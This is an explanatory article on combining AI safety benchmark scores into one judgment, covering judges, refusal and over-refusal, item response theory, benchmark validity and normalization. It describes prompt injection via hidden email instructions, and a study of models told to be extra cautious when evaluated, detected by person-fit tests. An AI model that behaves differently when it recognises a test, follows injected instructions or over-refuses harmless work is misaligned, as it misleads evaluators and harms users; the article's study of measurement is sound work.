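# Combining many safety benchmark results into one judgment about an AI model

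## What safety benchmarks report and what a combined judgment is for

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a method for scoring an AI model's responses to them, meant to show how safely the model behaves. An item may be a question, a request for harmful help, or a simulated office in which the model works as an agent, reading email and running programs. Most benchmarks cover one kind of hazard, such as leaking private data or helping with weapons. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Anyone who wants to call a model safe, or safer than another, therefore has to combine several results. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many scores into one number, ranking or verdict, such as taking the average or going by the lowest score.

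The choice of rule can matter a lot. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, presenting each item in several wordings and settings. They scored each model first by averaging over all its responses, then by counting only its worst response to each item. Every model's score fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100, although the responses were the same.

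Safety benchmarks also differ from ordinary computer science benchmarks, which measure how well a system does a task. Yu and colleagues compare two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 writes more coherently and knows more, but one may still judge it less safe, because GPT-2 is too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

### From a response to a score

Every benchmark needs a judge, which is the program, model or rubric used to decide whether a response counts as safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks for agents. In 28 of them, a program applies fixed rules, such as checking whether the agent called the attacker's tool. Seven use another language model as the judge, four combine the two methods, and one uses rubrics that people wrote for each task.

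In one small check, language models graded responses about as consistently as people did. Emmerson and colleagues had two people grade just under a hundred responses that two language models had also graded. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. Kappa was 0.82 between the two people, and 0.78 and 0.79 between the people and each of the models. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to grade 12 of the responses.

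Agreement between judges does not settle how strict they should be. A system card reports a developer's tests of a model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, includes an example. When asked about injecting a drug, the model declined to name a dose but described how to make an injection safer. The judge flagged many responses like this for their procedural detail, even where the model had actively discouraged drug use. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively to see more kinds of failure, and a more lenient judge would have given the same model a higher score.

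Most judges also return only a yes or a no. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of items passed or failed, and only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a needless notification and one that transfers $10,000 to the wrong account. Each error can count as one failed item. Halving the share of failures also does not necessarily halve the harm outside the test.

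### Which way the numbers run

The results themselves come in several kinds, and Anthropic's system card contains most of them. The company offers one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5.1, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted organizations. (It has since released a successor, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.)

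A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down, so a higher rate is safer. Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious programming requests, such as to write malware or code that knocks websites offline, and ran each one ten times. The model refused in 90.3% of runs.

That figure means little alone, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Evaluators therefore also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they look harmful. Lower is better, though a high rate reduces usefulness more than safety. On harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, the model's over-refusal rate was 0%. Improving one rate can worsen the other. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Many benchmarks would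 miss the increase in over-refusal. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 measure only unsafe behavior, so they cannot distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything.

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that make a model misbehave, so a higher rate means a less safe model. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read. For example, invisible text in an email might tell the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 such attacks across 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. Against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust of the other developers' models, the chance with 15 attempts was 9.2%. Attack success rates that assume different numbers of attempts are not comparable.

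Some benchmarks involve no attacker. ODCV-Bench places an agent in 40 work scenarios where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help it reach a performance target. It reports the rate of misaligned actions, which is the share of runs in which a panel of four language models rated the agent's violation as serious. A higher rate means the agent is less safe. In the results that Li and colleagues compiled, the rate was 12% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 67% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

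Other benchmarks test dangerous capabilities, measuring what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 out of 1, while human experts had averaged 0.221. A higher score on such a test means more potential danger, although a model that knows the answers may still refuse to share them with someone who might misuse them.

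A few measures are best when they are neither high nor low, such as the bias score that Anthropic also reports, for which zero is best. The model scored −0.91% on one part of that test, which means it was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype than when it would have contradicted one.

A first step is to convert as many results as possible into safe scores. A safe score is the percentage of a benchmark's items on which the model behaved safely, so a higher score is always safer. An attack success rate of 1% becomes a safe score of 99. The virology result cannot be converted this way, because answering 58% of the questions correctly does not make a model 42% safe.

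Converting every score so that higher means safer does not make the scores comparable. Anthropic warns against comparing its scores for long conversations across subjects, because each subject has its own grading rubric. The figures also describe different versions of the model. Anthropic tested responses to harmful requests both with and without the standing instructions from its chat product. It ran the prompt-injection tests with some protective filters switched on, which sent part of the traffic to an older model. For a test of running political influence campaigns, it used a variant with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide the model's abilities. A single number combining all these results would not describe any version that people use.

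### Ranking, grading and deciding on release

People combine safety results for three purposes, and a result that serves one of them may be useless for another.

A company choosing a model for its customer service wants a ranking, as does a journalist comparing developers. Only the order matters to them. Even two models from the same developer can be hard to order, as Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 and the slightly older Claude Opus 5 show:

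| Test | Better result is | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing malicious coding requests | higher | 90.3% | 83.6% |
| Prompt injection, 15 attempts | lower | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Refusing malicious computer-use tasks | higher | 85.71% | 93.75% |
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | higher | 94.67% | 96.34% |

Each model is ahead on two of the four tests. A buyer whose agents will read email from strangers has good reason to favor Fable 5.1, but that judgment depends on the buyer's needs and doesn't follow from the four results alone.

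Regulators have to grade one model against a standard, since the best of several unsafe models is still unsafe. As Emmerson and colleagues explain, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. Systemic risks are those whose effects can spread at scale and affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society more broadly. The EU's Code of Practice prioritizes four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and humans losing control of a model. The Act does not specify which technical tests give good evidence about these risks, so someone still has to choose the benchmarks and decide what score is good enough.

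Grades also suit the public, because a reader can interpret one without knowing about the other models. Emmerson and colleagues' public dashboard gives each model a letter grade from F- to A+ based only on its own score. A model with a B therefore keeps that grade when a better model is added, although its rank may fall.

Developers also rank and grade their models, but before a launch they must decide whether to release a model and under what conditions. Anthropic concluded under its own safety framework that its new model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company still released the model, with strong safeguards for general users and looser ones for vetted organizations. A rank or grade could not have produced that decision, because it depended on what safeguards were available.

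The safeguards can also change how much a poor score matters. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of harmless responses among the five Claude models Anthropic compared. With the chat product's instructions, its rate rose to 99.53%, just below the best rate of 99.54%, so its rank depended on the setup.

Some results leave a developer without a clear answer. In the influence-campaign test, the variant with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 on one scenario and 28.5 on the other, within the range Anthropic associates with its higher level of concern. But the scores were near the test's ceiling and the campaign's targets were simulated users. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. People ranking models can leave such a test out, but a developer has to decide whether to release the model before the question is settled.

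### Three invented models

Real results involve all these complications at once, which makes it hard to see what the aggregation rule itself contributes. The following example removes them by using invented models and numbers. Every entry is a safe score from 0 to 100 with no measurement error, and the example leaves out over-refusal and dangerous capability.

| Benchmark | The model behaves safely if it... | Model A | Model B | Model C |
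|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | declines a plain request for harmful help | 98 | 90 | 99 |
| Jailbreaks | declines such a request when the user disguises it | 97 | 88 | 99 |
| Prompt injection | ignores instructions hidden in what it reads | 96 | 87 | 75 |
| Harmful agent tasks | declines to carry out a harmful task with tools | 95 | 86 | 80 |
| Honesty | does not assert falsehoods under pressure | 94 | 89 | 99 |
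| Keeping to constraints | pursues its target without breaking the rules | 93 | 88 | 99 |
| Refusing weapons help | gives no useful help towards a weapon | 40 | 85 | 78 |
| Privacy | does not pass on confidential information | 92 | 87 | 99 |

These scores don't clearly show which of the three models is safest. Model A does well on everything except weapons, where it gave useful help on 60% of items, and a regulator might reject it on that result alone. Model C is close to perfect on five benchmarks, but it followed the hidden instruction on a quarter of the prompt-injection items, which would worry a company that wants an agent to read its mail. Model B scores between 85 and 90 on every benchmark, but it is the worst of the three on five of the eight.

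## Checking whether the benchmarks measure the same thing

Averaging the eight scores in the table of invented models assumes that every benchmark measures the same thing, safety. This is reasonable when two benchmarks both measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests, because their average is a steadier estimate of that tendency than either score alone. It is misleading when one benchmark measures refusing harmful requests and the other measures answering harmless ones. A model can then rise on the first and fall by the same amount on the second, which leaves the average unchanged even though the model has changed a great deal.

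Evaluators need to know what the benchmarks have in common before rescaling or weighting their scores. Benchmark names and descriptions help, but better evidence comes from running many models on the same benchmarks and seeing whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. Researchers use these patterns to infer latent traits, unobserved quantities such as strictness in refusing that would explain why certain scores are correlated.

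### Modeling single responses

The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed to measure human ability from test answers. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a particular AI model responds safely to a particular test item:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the AI model's latent trait. Each model has one value, and a higher value means safer responses.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of responding safely.
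- a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply that chance rises as θ passes b.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Software estimates all these values together from a table showing which models responded safely to which items.

Suppose an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. A model with θ = 1 responds safely 73% of the time, and a model with θ = −1 does so 27% of the time. For a second item with the same difficulty but discrimination 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, so a single response to it is much better evidence about which model is safer. A plain safe score counts both items equally. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the formula to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items within each benchmark.

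The formula can also separate models whose safe scores are almost the same. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1,000 hostile conversations from the Anthropic Red Team benchmark. Of 77 models, 67 had safe scores above 95, but their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This range overstates the differences between the models because the logistic function stretches the top of the scale. A model scoring 95.7 and one scoring 99.9 differ by 42 responses out of 1,000.

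Another use is finding faulty items. If stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to give the official answer, the official answer may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for this pattern in seven benchmarks, using a four-parameter version of the formula and responses from 114 models. A language model that weighed the judgments of several strong models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabeled. Most of those items tested knowledge or preferences between answers, but the same search would work on any safety benchmark with fixed answers.

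The same approach can flag a model that behaves inconsistently during testing. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of responses, even if its total score is ordinary. In people, such a pattern can indicate cheating or carelessness. An AI model might show it if it recognizes some items as tests and behaves more cautiously on those.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction covered every item, in others only the harm category where the model was weakest, and in others only items containing a trigger phrase. They then calculated how improbable each set of responses was, and set the cutoff so it would wrongly flag one ordinary model in ten.

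The test caught 90% of the runs where models were cautious only in their weakest category and 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs where models were cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing a model's trait with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs, and the two tests together caught at least 94% of each kind of run. But all these models were following a simple instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to evade the tests might be harder to catch. A flag is a good reason to retest a model before combining its scores, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

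### How many traits the scores contain

To learn whether the eight benchmarks measure a common trait, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from up to 192 models to 5,255 items and estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores, looking for a small number of underlying traits that could reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.)

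One trait explained 47% of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ, while two traits explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-trait version also fitted badly, scoring 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit for which researchers usually want a value below about 0.08. The researchers preferred three traits to two, but one of their statistical checks favored two, and they say they cannot cleanly settle the question.

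| Trait | Benchmarks | What grades the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | a language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a text-similarity program or a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | a search for set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of harmful requests, and their scores have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, so a model scores well by answering its harmless requests. Its correlations with the other two range from −0.67 to −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too.

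A plain average can reward a model for refusing too much. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal alone. A model that refused everything would score close to 100 on the five and 0 on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of about 83 across those six.

Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), and contextual harm was moderately correlated with it (0.65). The groups do not match the benchmarks' own descriptions very well. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, but neither was grouped with HarmBench.

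### Benchmarks that share a label

Social scientists say a measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different concepts. For example, a bathroom scale should agree closely with another scale and less closely with a tape measure.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, 39 on safety and 17 on capabilities such as reasoning. They ran 53 models and gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a common label, such as "refusal" or "bias." After removing four benchmarks on which models barely differed and four with formatting problems, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

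Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models in different orders, whereas capability benchmarks with the same label ranked them similarly. Within the refusal, bias and safety-detection groups, correlations between pairs of benchmarks were frequently near zero or negative. Replacing one refusal benchmark with another could therefore produce quite a different ranking.

The clearest separation was again between refusal and over-refusal. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict individual responses, using either one trait per model for a pair of benchmarks or a separate trait for each benchmark. Separate traits improved the predictions more when one benchmark measured refusal and the other over-refusal than for any other pairing of labels. Two teams using different sets of models have now found this conflict, which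 makes it the best-supported result in this area.

A benchmark's format also affects how closely its results match those of other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues examined reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks that used multiple choice, free answers compared with a key, or free answers graded by a language model. A shared format predicted a high correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal benchmarks.

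That result casts some doubt on the three traits in the table above, because each has its own kind of grading. A language model grades all four benchmarks in the first group, and the two in the last group are the only ones that rely on finding set phrases. With eight benchmarks, this could be a coincidence, since benchmarks on similar subjects often use similar graders. But part of the apparent difference between refusal strictness and contextual harm may come from the graders. Scoring the responses to several benchmarks in more than one way would help separate the two explanations.

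### Scores that track general ability

A safety benchmark may also turn out to measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues raised this concern in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to passing off ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Desai and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. Larger models will tend to score higher on a benchmark that mostly reflects capability, whether or not their developers did anything about safety.

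Desai and colleagues found the same problem in more recent data. Benchmarks labeled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks that shared their label. One example is BBQ, a bias benchmark with questions about ambiguous situations. A typical question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to their order on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

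Sometimes the connection with capability depends on which statistic the evaluator reports. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for agents in July 2026. One was R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. The researchers compared the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the correlation between the two rankings of 20 models:

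| Statistic for R-Judge | What it measures | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | success at finding unsafe records without false alarms | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | average accuracy on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 |
| Specificity | share of safe records that the model labels safe | 0.16 |

All three rows use the same model responses. Knowledgeable models were better at spotting unsafe records, which raises F1 and balanced accuracy but does not affect specificity.

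A worse problem is that a program could score 0.69 on F1, the benchmark's main statistic, by labeling every record "unsafe", because about 53% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Testing such a program takes almost no effort and is worth doing for any benchmark before its scores go into a combined judgment.

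Low capability can also make a model look safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, such as a fraud that takes several steps. An agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety, just like one that refuses. In the results from Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm. Its score may reflect incompetence as much as caution. The model resisted only 32% of the prompt injections in another benchmark, InjecAgent, and labeled only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe.

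A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful, because recognizing danger takes knowledge and a model that knows more may be safer in that respect. But five such benchmarks are not five independent pieces of evidence about safety, and an average that includes them all will partly rank models by general ability.

### Agreement among agent benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also asked whether one agent benchmark could replace another. With 18 models, they found a correlation of +0.02 between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that were better at recognizing harmless behavior were more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

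Chance could easily have produced the first result. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of seven at random from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Eighteen models is still a small sample, and removing all of one developer's models moved the correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. So these data show no trade-off, but they cannot rule out a modest one.

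Li and colleagues, whose catalogue of agent benchmarks appeared earlier, tested agreement across four benchmarks at once. They ran twelve models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, another test of prompt injection, and took results for ODCV-Bench from its developers. To measure agreement they used Kendall's W. One ranks the models on each benchmark, adds up each model's ranks, and sees how far apart the totals are:

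W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. If two benchmarks rank three models in the same order, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, S is 8, and W is 1. If the second benchmark reverses the order, every total is 4 and W is 0.

For the eleven models with results on all four benchmarks, Li and colleagues reported a W of 0.10. Unrelated rankings would show at least that much agreement 94% of the time. They concluded that different benchmarks can lead to contradictory judgments about safety. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

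One reason to be careful with this figure is that InjecAgent hardly ranked the models, because ten of the eleven had an attack success rate of zero. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19. That is still no sign of agreement, because random rankings on four benchmarks give an average W of 0.25.

The second reason is more serious, because the AgentDojo scores may be reversed. AgentDojo reports a value called "security," and Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as 1 minus security. That is correct if security is the share of attacks the agent resisted, but if it is the share that succeeded, the subtraction makes the safest models look the least safe.

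The documentation is unclear about whether AgentDojo's security score measures attacks resisted or attacks that succeeded. Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo through Inspect, a framework for running AI tests. The page for that version, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, defines security as whether the agent "avoided executing the attacker's malicious goal," but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in parentheses, which is the opposite. Invariant Labs, a company that helped develop AgentDojo, describes security as "whether an attacker can achieve their goal."

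The scores themselves suggest that the published table reverses AgentDojo's results. According to the table, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same three models resisted every attack in InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection. When Inspect Evals ran AgentDojo on two much older models, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% of the time against GPT-4o. It would be odd for their successors to fail every time against the same kind of attack.

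Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that very capable agents follow every instruction, including an attacker's. They point out that the models' order was similar across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but it would be just as similar if all the scores were reversed. Llama 4 Maverick's results do count against a reversal. InjecAgent attacks on it succeeded 42% of the time, by far the highest rate for any model. If the AgentDojo scores were reversed, attacks on it there would succeed only 8% of the time, making it one of the more resistant models.

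The question remains unresolved, and settling it would require comparing the scoring code with logs of individual attacks. If the AgentDojo scores are reversed, W rises to about 0.56, a level that unrelated rankings would reach only about 1% of the time. The conclusion would then change from no agreement to moderate agreement.

Even then, much of the agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would be last on all four benchmarks. The other ten models are tied on InjecAgent, so excluding Grok 4.20 leaves only three benchmarks to compare, and W for those three is about 0.48. Chance would produce at least that much agreement roughly one time in six.

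Evaluators can catch this kind of mistake with little effort by reading a few transcripts of attacks that clearly succeeded and checking which way the score moved. They have good reason to do this when W is well below its chance level, or when two benchmarks for the same hazard have a strong negative correlation.

### Why low agreement may be no fault of the benchmarks

Low agreement can also reflect real differences between hazards. A developer may have worked hard to stop a model from leaking customers' addresses but neglected to stop it from helping someone make a weapon, so benchmarks for different hazards won't necessarily rank models in the same order. Wang and colleagues state that disagreement does not invalidate any of their four benchmarks.

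Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up points for five signs, including heartbeat and breathing. The signs need not be correlated for the total to be useful, because each bears on whether the baby needs help. A safety score could likewise summarize several separate things that people care about.

This is a good defense of combining unrelated benchmarks, but it changes what the combined number means. An average of several tests of one trait estimates that trait and can help predict how a model would do on another test of it. A total across unrelated hazards predicts nothing about an untested hazard, and its meaning depends entirely on which hazards someone chose to include and how they weighted each one. Decades of medical use support the Apgar score's choice of signs, but no set of safety benchmarks has comparable support.

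The defense is also weaker for benchmarks meant to measure the same hazard. A model's resistance to prompt injection may well be unrelated to its honesty, but if it resists every injection in one benchmark and none in another, either the two tests use very different attacks or something has gone wrong. Desai and colleagues note that a low correlation between benchmarks with the same label may mean that one is invalid or that they define the concept in different but reasonable ways. The only way to tell which explanation is right is to read the items.

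### Grouping benchmarks before combining them

An evaluator can begin by sorting the benchmarks by the tasks they contain rather than by their names, and then check the correlations between benchmarks in the same group. These correlations have to come from a large set of models, since the results from Wang and colleagues show how misleading a set of seven can be. An evaluator comparing three models can use correlations that others have measured. Desai and colleagues have published their models' responses and scores for this purpose, so someone with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which benchmarks it resembles.

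If two benchmarks ask for the same behavior and rank models in nearly the same order, the evaluator should merge them into one score. Otherwise that behavior counts twice. The effect can be large enough to change the result, as the invented models show. Suppose that a large study found the harmful-requests and jailbreaks benchmarks to be near-duplicates:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
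| Average of all eight scores | 88.1 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Average after merging the two | 86.8 | 87.3 | 89.9 |

Model A is ahead of Model B in the first row and behind it in the second. This is a reversal, a change in which model ranks as safer that is caused by the method rather than the models. The first average counted refusal of harmful requests twice, which helped Model A because it is good at refusing them. After the merger, Model A's poor score on weapons counts for one-seventh of the total instead of one-eighth.

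A high correlation between two benchmarks is not enough to justify merging them. A privacy benchmark and a weapons benchmark can rank models similarly because both track general ability. Merging them would give two separate hazards the weight of one. A future model could also do well on one and badly on the other, even if earlier models ranked similarly on both.

A benchmark on which every model gets nearly the same score needs different treatment. InjecAgent barely helped rank the models that Li and colleagues tested, but it showed that ten of them resisted all 50 attacks. Someone grading a model or deciding whether to release it may want to keep that result.

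When improving one trait tends to worsen another, evaluators should report the two scores separately. Refusal and over-refusal are the clearest case. Combining them requires deciding how many harmless requests a model may wrongly refuse for each harmful answer it prevents. A hospital and a children's toy company could reasonably decide differently, and they can't base that choice on correlations between benchmarks.

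## Putting scores on a common scale and weighting them

After merging duplicate benchmarks, an evaluator may still have scores in different units. One benchmark might report the percentage of safe responses, another an average harm rating from 1 to 5, and a third how many attempts an attacker needed. Normalization rescales such scores so that they can be compared or added, and weighting sets how much each one counts. The two steps overlap, because stretching a benchmark's scale has the same effect on a total as raising its weight.

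### Which calculations a scale allows

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the best-known account of which statistics suit which scales. He classified scales by how freely their numbers can be converted without changing what they mean. Length, for example, can be given equally well in inches or centimeters (*Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, 1996). A statistic suits a scale if the conclusions drawn from it stay the same under every permitted conversion.

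| Scale | Permitted relabeling | What it adds | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any exchange of labels | counts, most common category | type of harm |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | median, percentiles | harm rating from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | mean, standard deviation | latent trait estimated from responses |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | ratios, logarithms | number of successful attacks |

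Averaging ordinal ratings can rank models differently depending on which numbers label the levels. Suppose a judge rates two responses from each of two models, where 5 is the most harmful. One model gets two 3s and the other gets a 1 and a 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the second model looks safer. An ordinal scale records only that a 4 is worse than a 3, not by how much. If the level labeled 4 were labeled 8 instead, the averages would be 3 and 4.5, and the first model would look safer.

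People commonly average such ratings, and Stevens did not want to forbid it, because the results are often useful. He warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his categories to choose statistics at all, arguing that this ignores old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Someone combining benchmarks doesn't need to settle the dispute. They only need to try a few plausible sets of numbers for the rating levels and see whether the order of the models changes.

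Safe scores have a related problem, even though they are simple percentages. Raising a score from 50 to 51 or from 98 to 99 prevents one failure per hundred items. If each failure does about the same harm, averaging correctly gives the two improvements equal weight. But they differ in how much they slow a persistent attacker. If every attempt is independent, an attacker needs two attempts on average to break a model that scores 50, and barely more to break one that scores 51. Raising the score from 98 to 99 increases the average from 50 attempts to 100.

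### What happens when the units change

Suppose models P and Q take two safety tests, each scored out of 100. P scores 90 and 60, and Q scores 70 and 75, so P has the higher average, 75 to 72.5. If the second test were scored out of 200 instead, P would have 90 and 120, Q would have 70 and 150, and Q would have the higher average, 110 to 105. Q's lead on the second test would grow from 15 points to 30, while P's lead on the first would stay at 20.

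Dividing every score by that of a reference model gets rid of the units but creates another problem. Computer scientists used to compare machines this way, dividing each machine's running times by those of a reference machine and averaging the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, showed that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions. The same thing can happen with attack success rates:

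| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attack 1 | 2% | 4% |
| Success rate of attack 2 | 8% | 4% |
| Average ratio, with X as the reference | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Average ratio, with Y as the reference | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Each model looks 25% less safe than the other when the other is the reference. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. In this example it gives 1.00 for both models under either reference. It works because the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals one geometric mean divided by another:

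G(x₁/r₁, x₂/r₂) = G(x₁, x₂) / G(r₁, r₂)

Here x stands for a model's results and r for the reference's. Changing the reference changes the divisor, but every model's result is still divided by the same number, so the order stays the same. Changing a test's units doesn't affect the order either. For example, P's geometric mean is 73.5 and Q's is 72.5, and scoring the second test out of 200 instead of 100 multiplies both by the square root of 2.

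A consistent order can still be wrong. If attackers try each attack 1,000 times, they succeed 100 times against X and 80 times against Y, yet the two models have the same geometric mean. The result also depends on whether the scores measure attacks that succeed or attacks that fail. If they measure the percentage that fail, X scores 98 and 92 and Y scores 96 and 96, so the geometric means are about 95 and 96 and Y wins. A single attack success rate of zero also makes a model's geometric mean zero, however badly it does against other attacks.

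The same questions came up long ago in work on composite indicators, which are single numbers that summarize many statistics about a country. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a detailed guide to building them. One of its examples divides temperature and humidity by the leading country's values and then combines the results. One country's total rises slightly over a year when temperatures are in Celsius but falls slightly when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. This happens because Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, so ratios of temperatures on them are meaningless.

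The handbook also notes that some data need no normalization. If every indicator is already the same kind of percentage, rescaling only discards information. Safe scores often meet this condition, at least nominally, so a plain average is worth considering before a more elaborate method.

### Rescaling by the best and worst models

The most familiar method of normalization is min–max scaling:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

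The best model on each benchmark gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes this as a commonly adopted method, to apply after making sure that higher always means better. The trouble is that the lowest and highest scores depend on which models happen to be in the comparison. Here are the three models again, before and after a fourth model, S, joins them:

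| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Rescaled average without S | Rescaled average with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Q | 70 | 75 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| R | 60 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| S | 0 | 55 | | 0.10 |

P leads Q until S, a terrible model that no buyer would consider, is added to the comparison. Q then leads P, although nobody has retested either of them. Without S, the scores on the first test span 30 points, so P's 20-point lead is worth two-thirds of the range. Adding S widens the range to 90 points, and the same lead is worth less than a quarter of it. Q's lead on the second test keeps its full value, so Q comes out ahead.

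Standardization has the same weakness. It subtracts the average of all models' scores on a benchmark from each model's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. P leads Q 0.59 to 0.52 when S is excluded but trails 0.52 to 1.03 when S is included.

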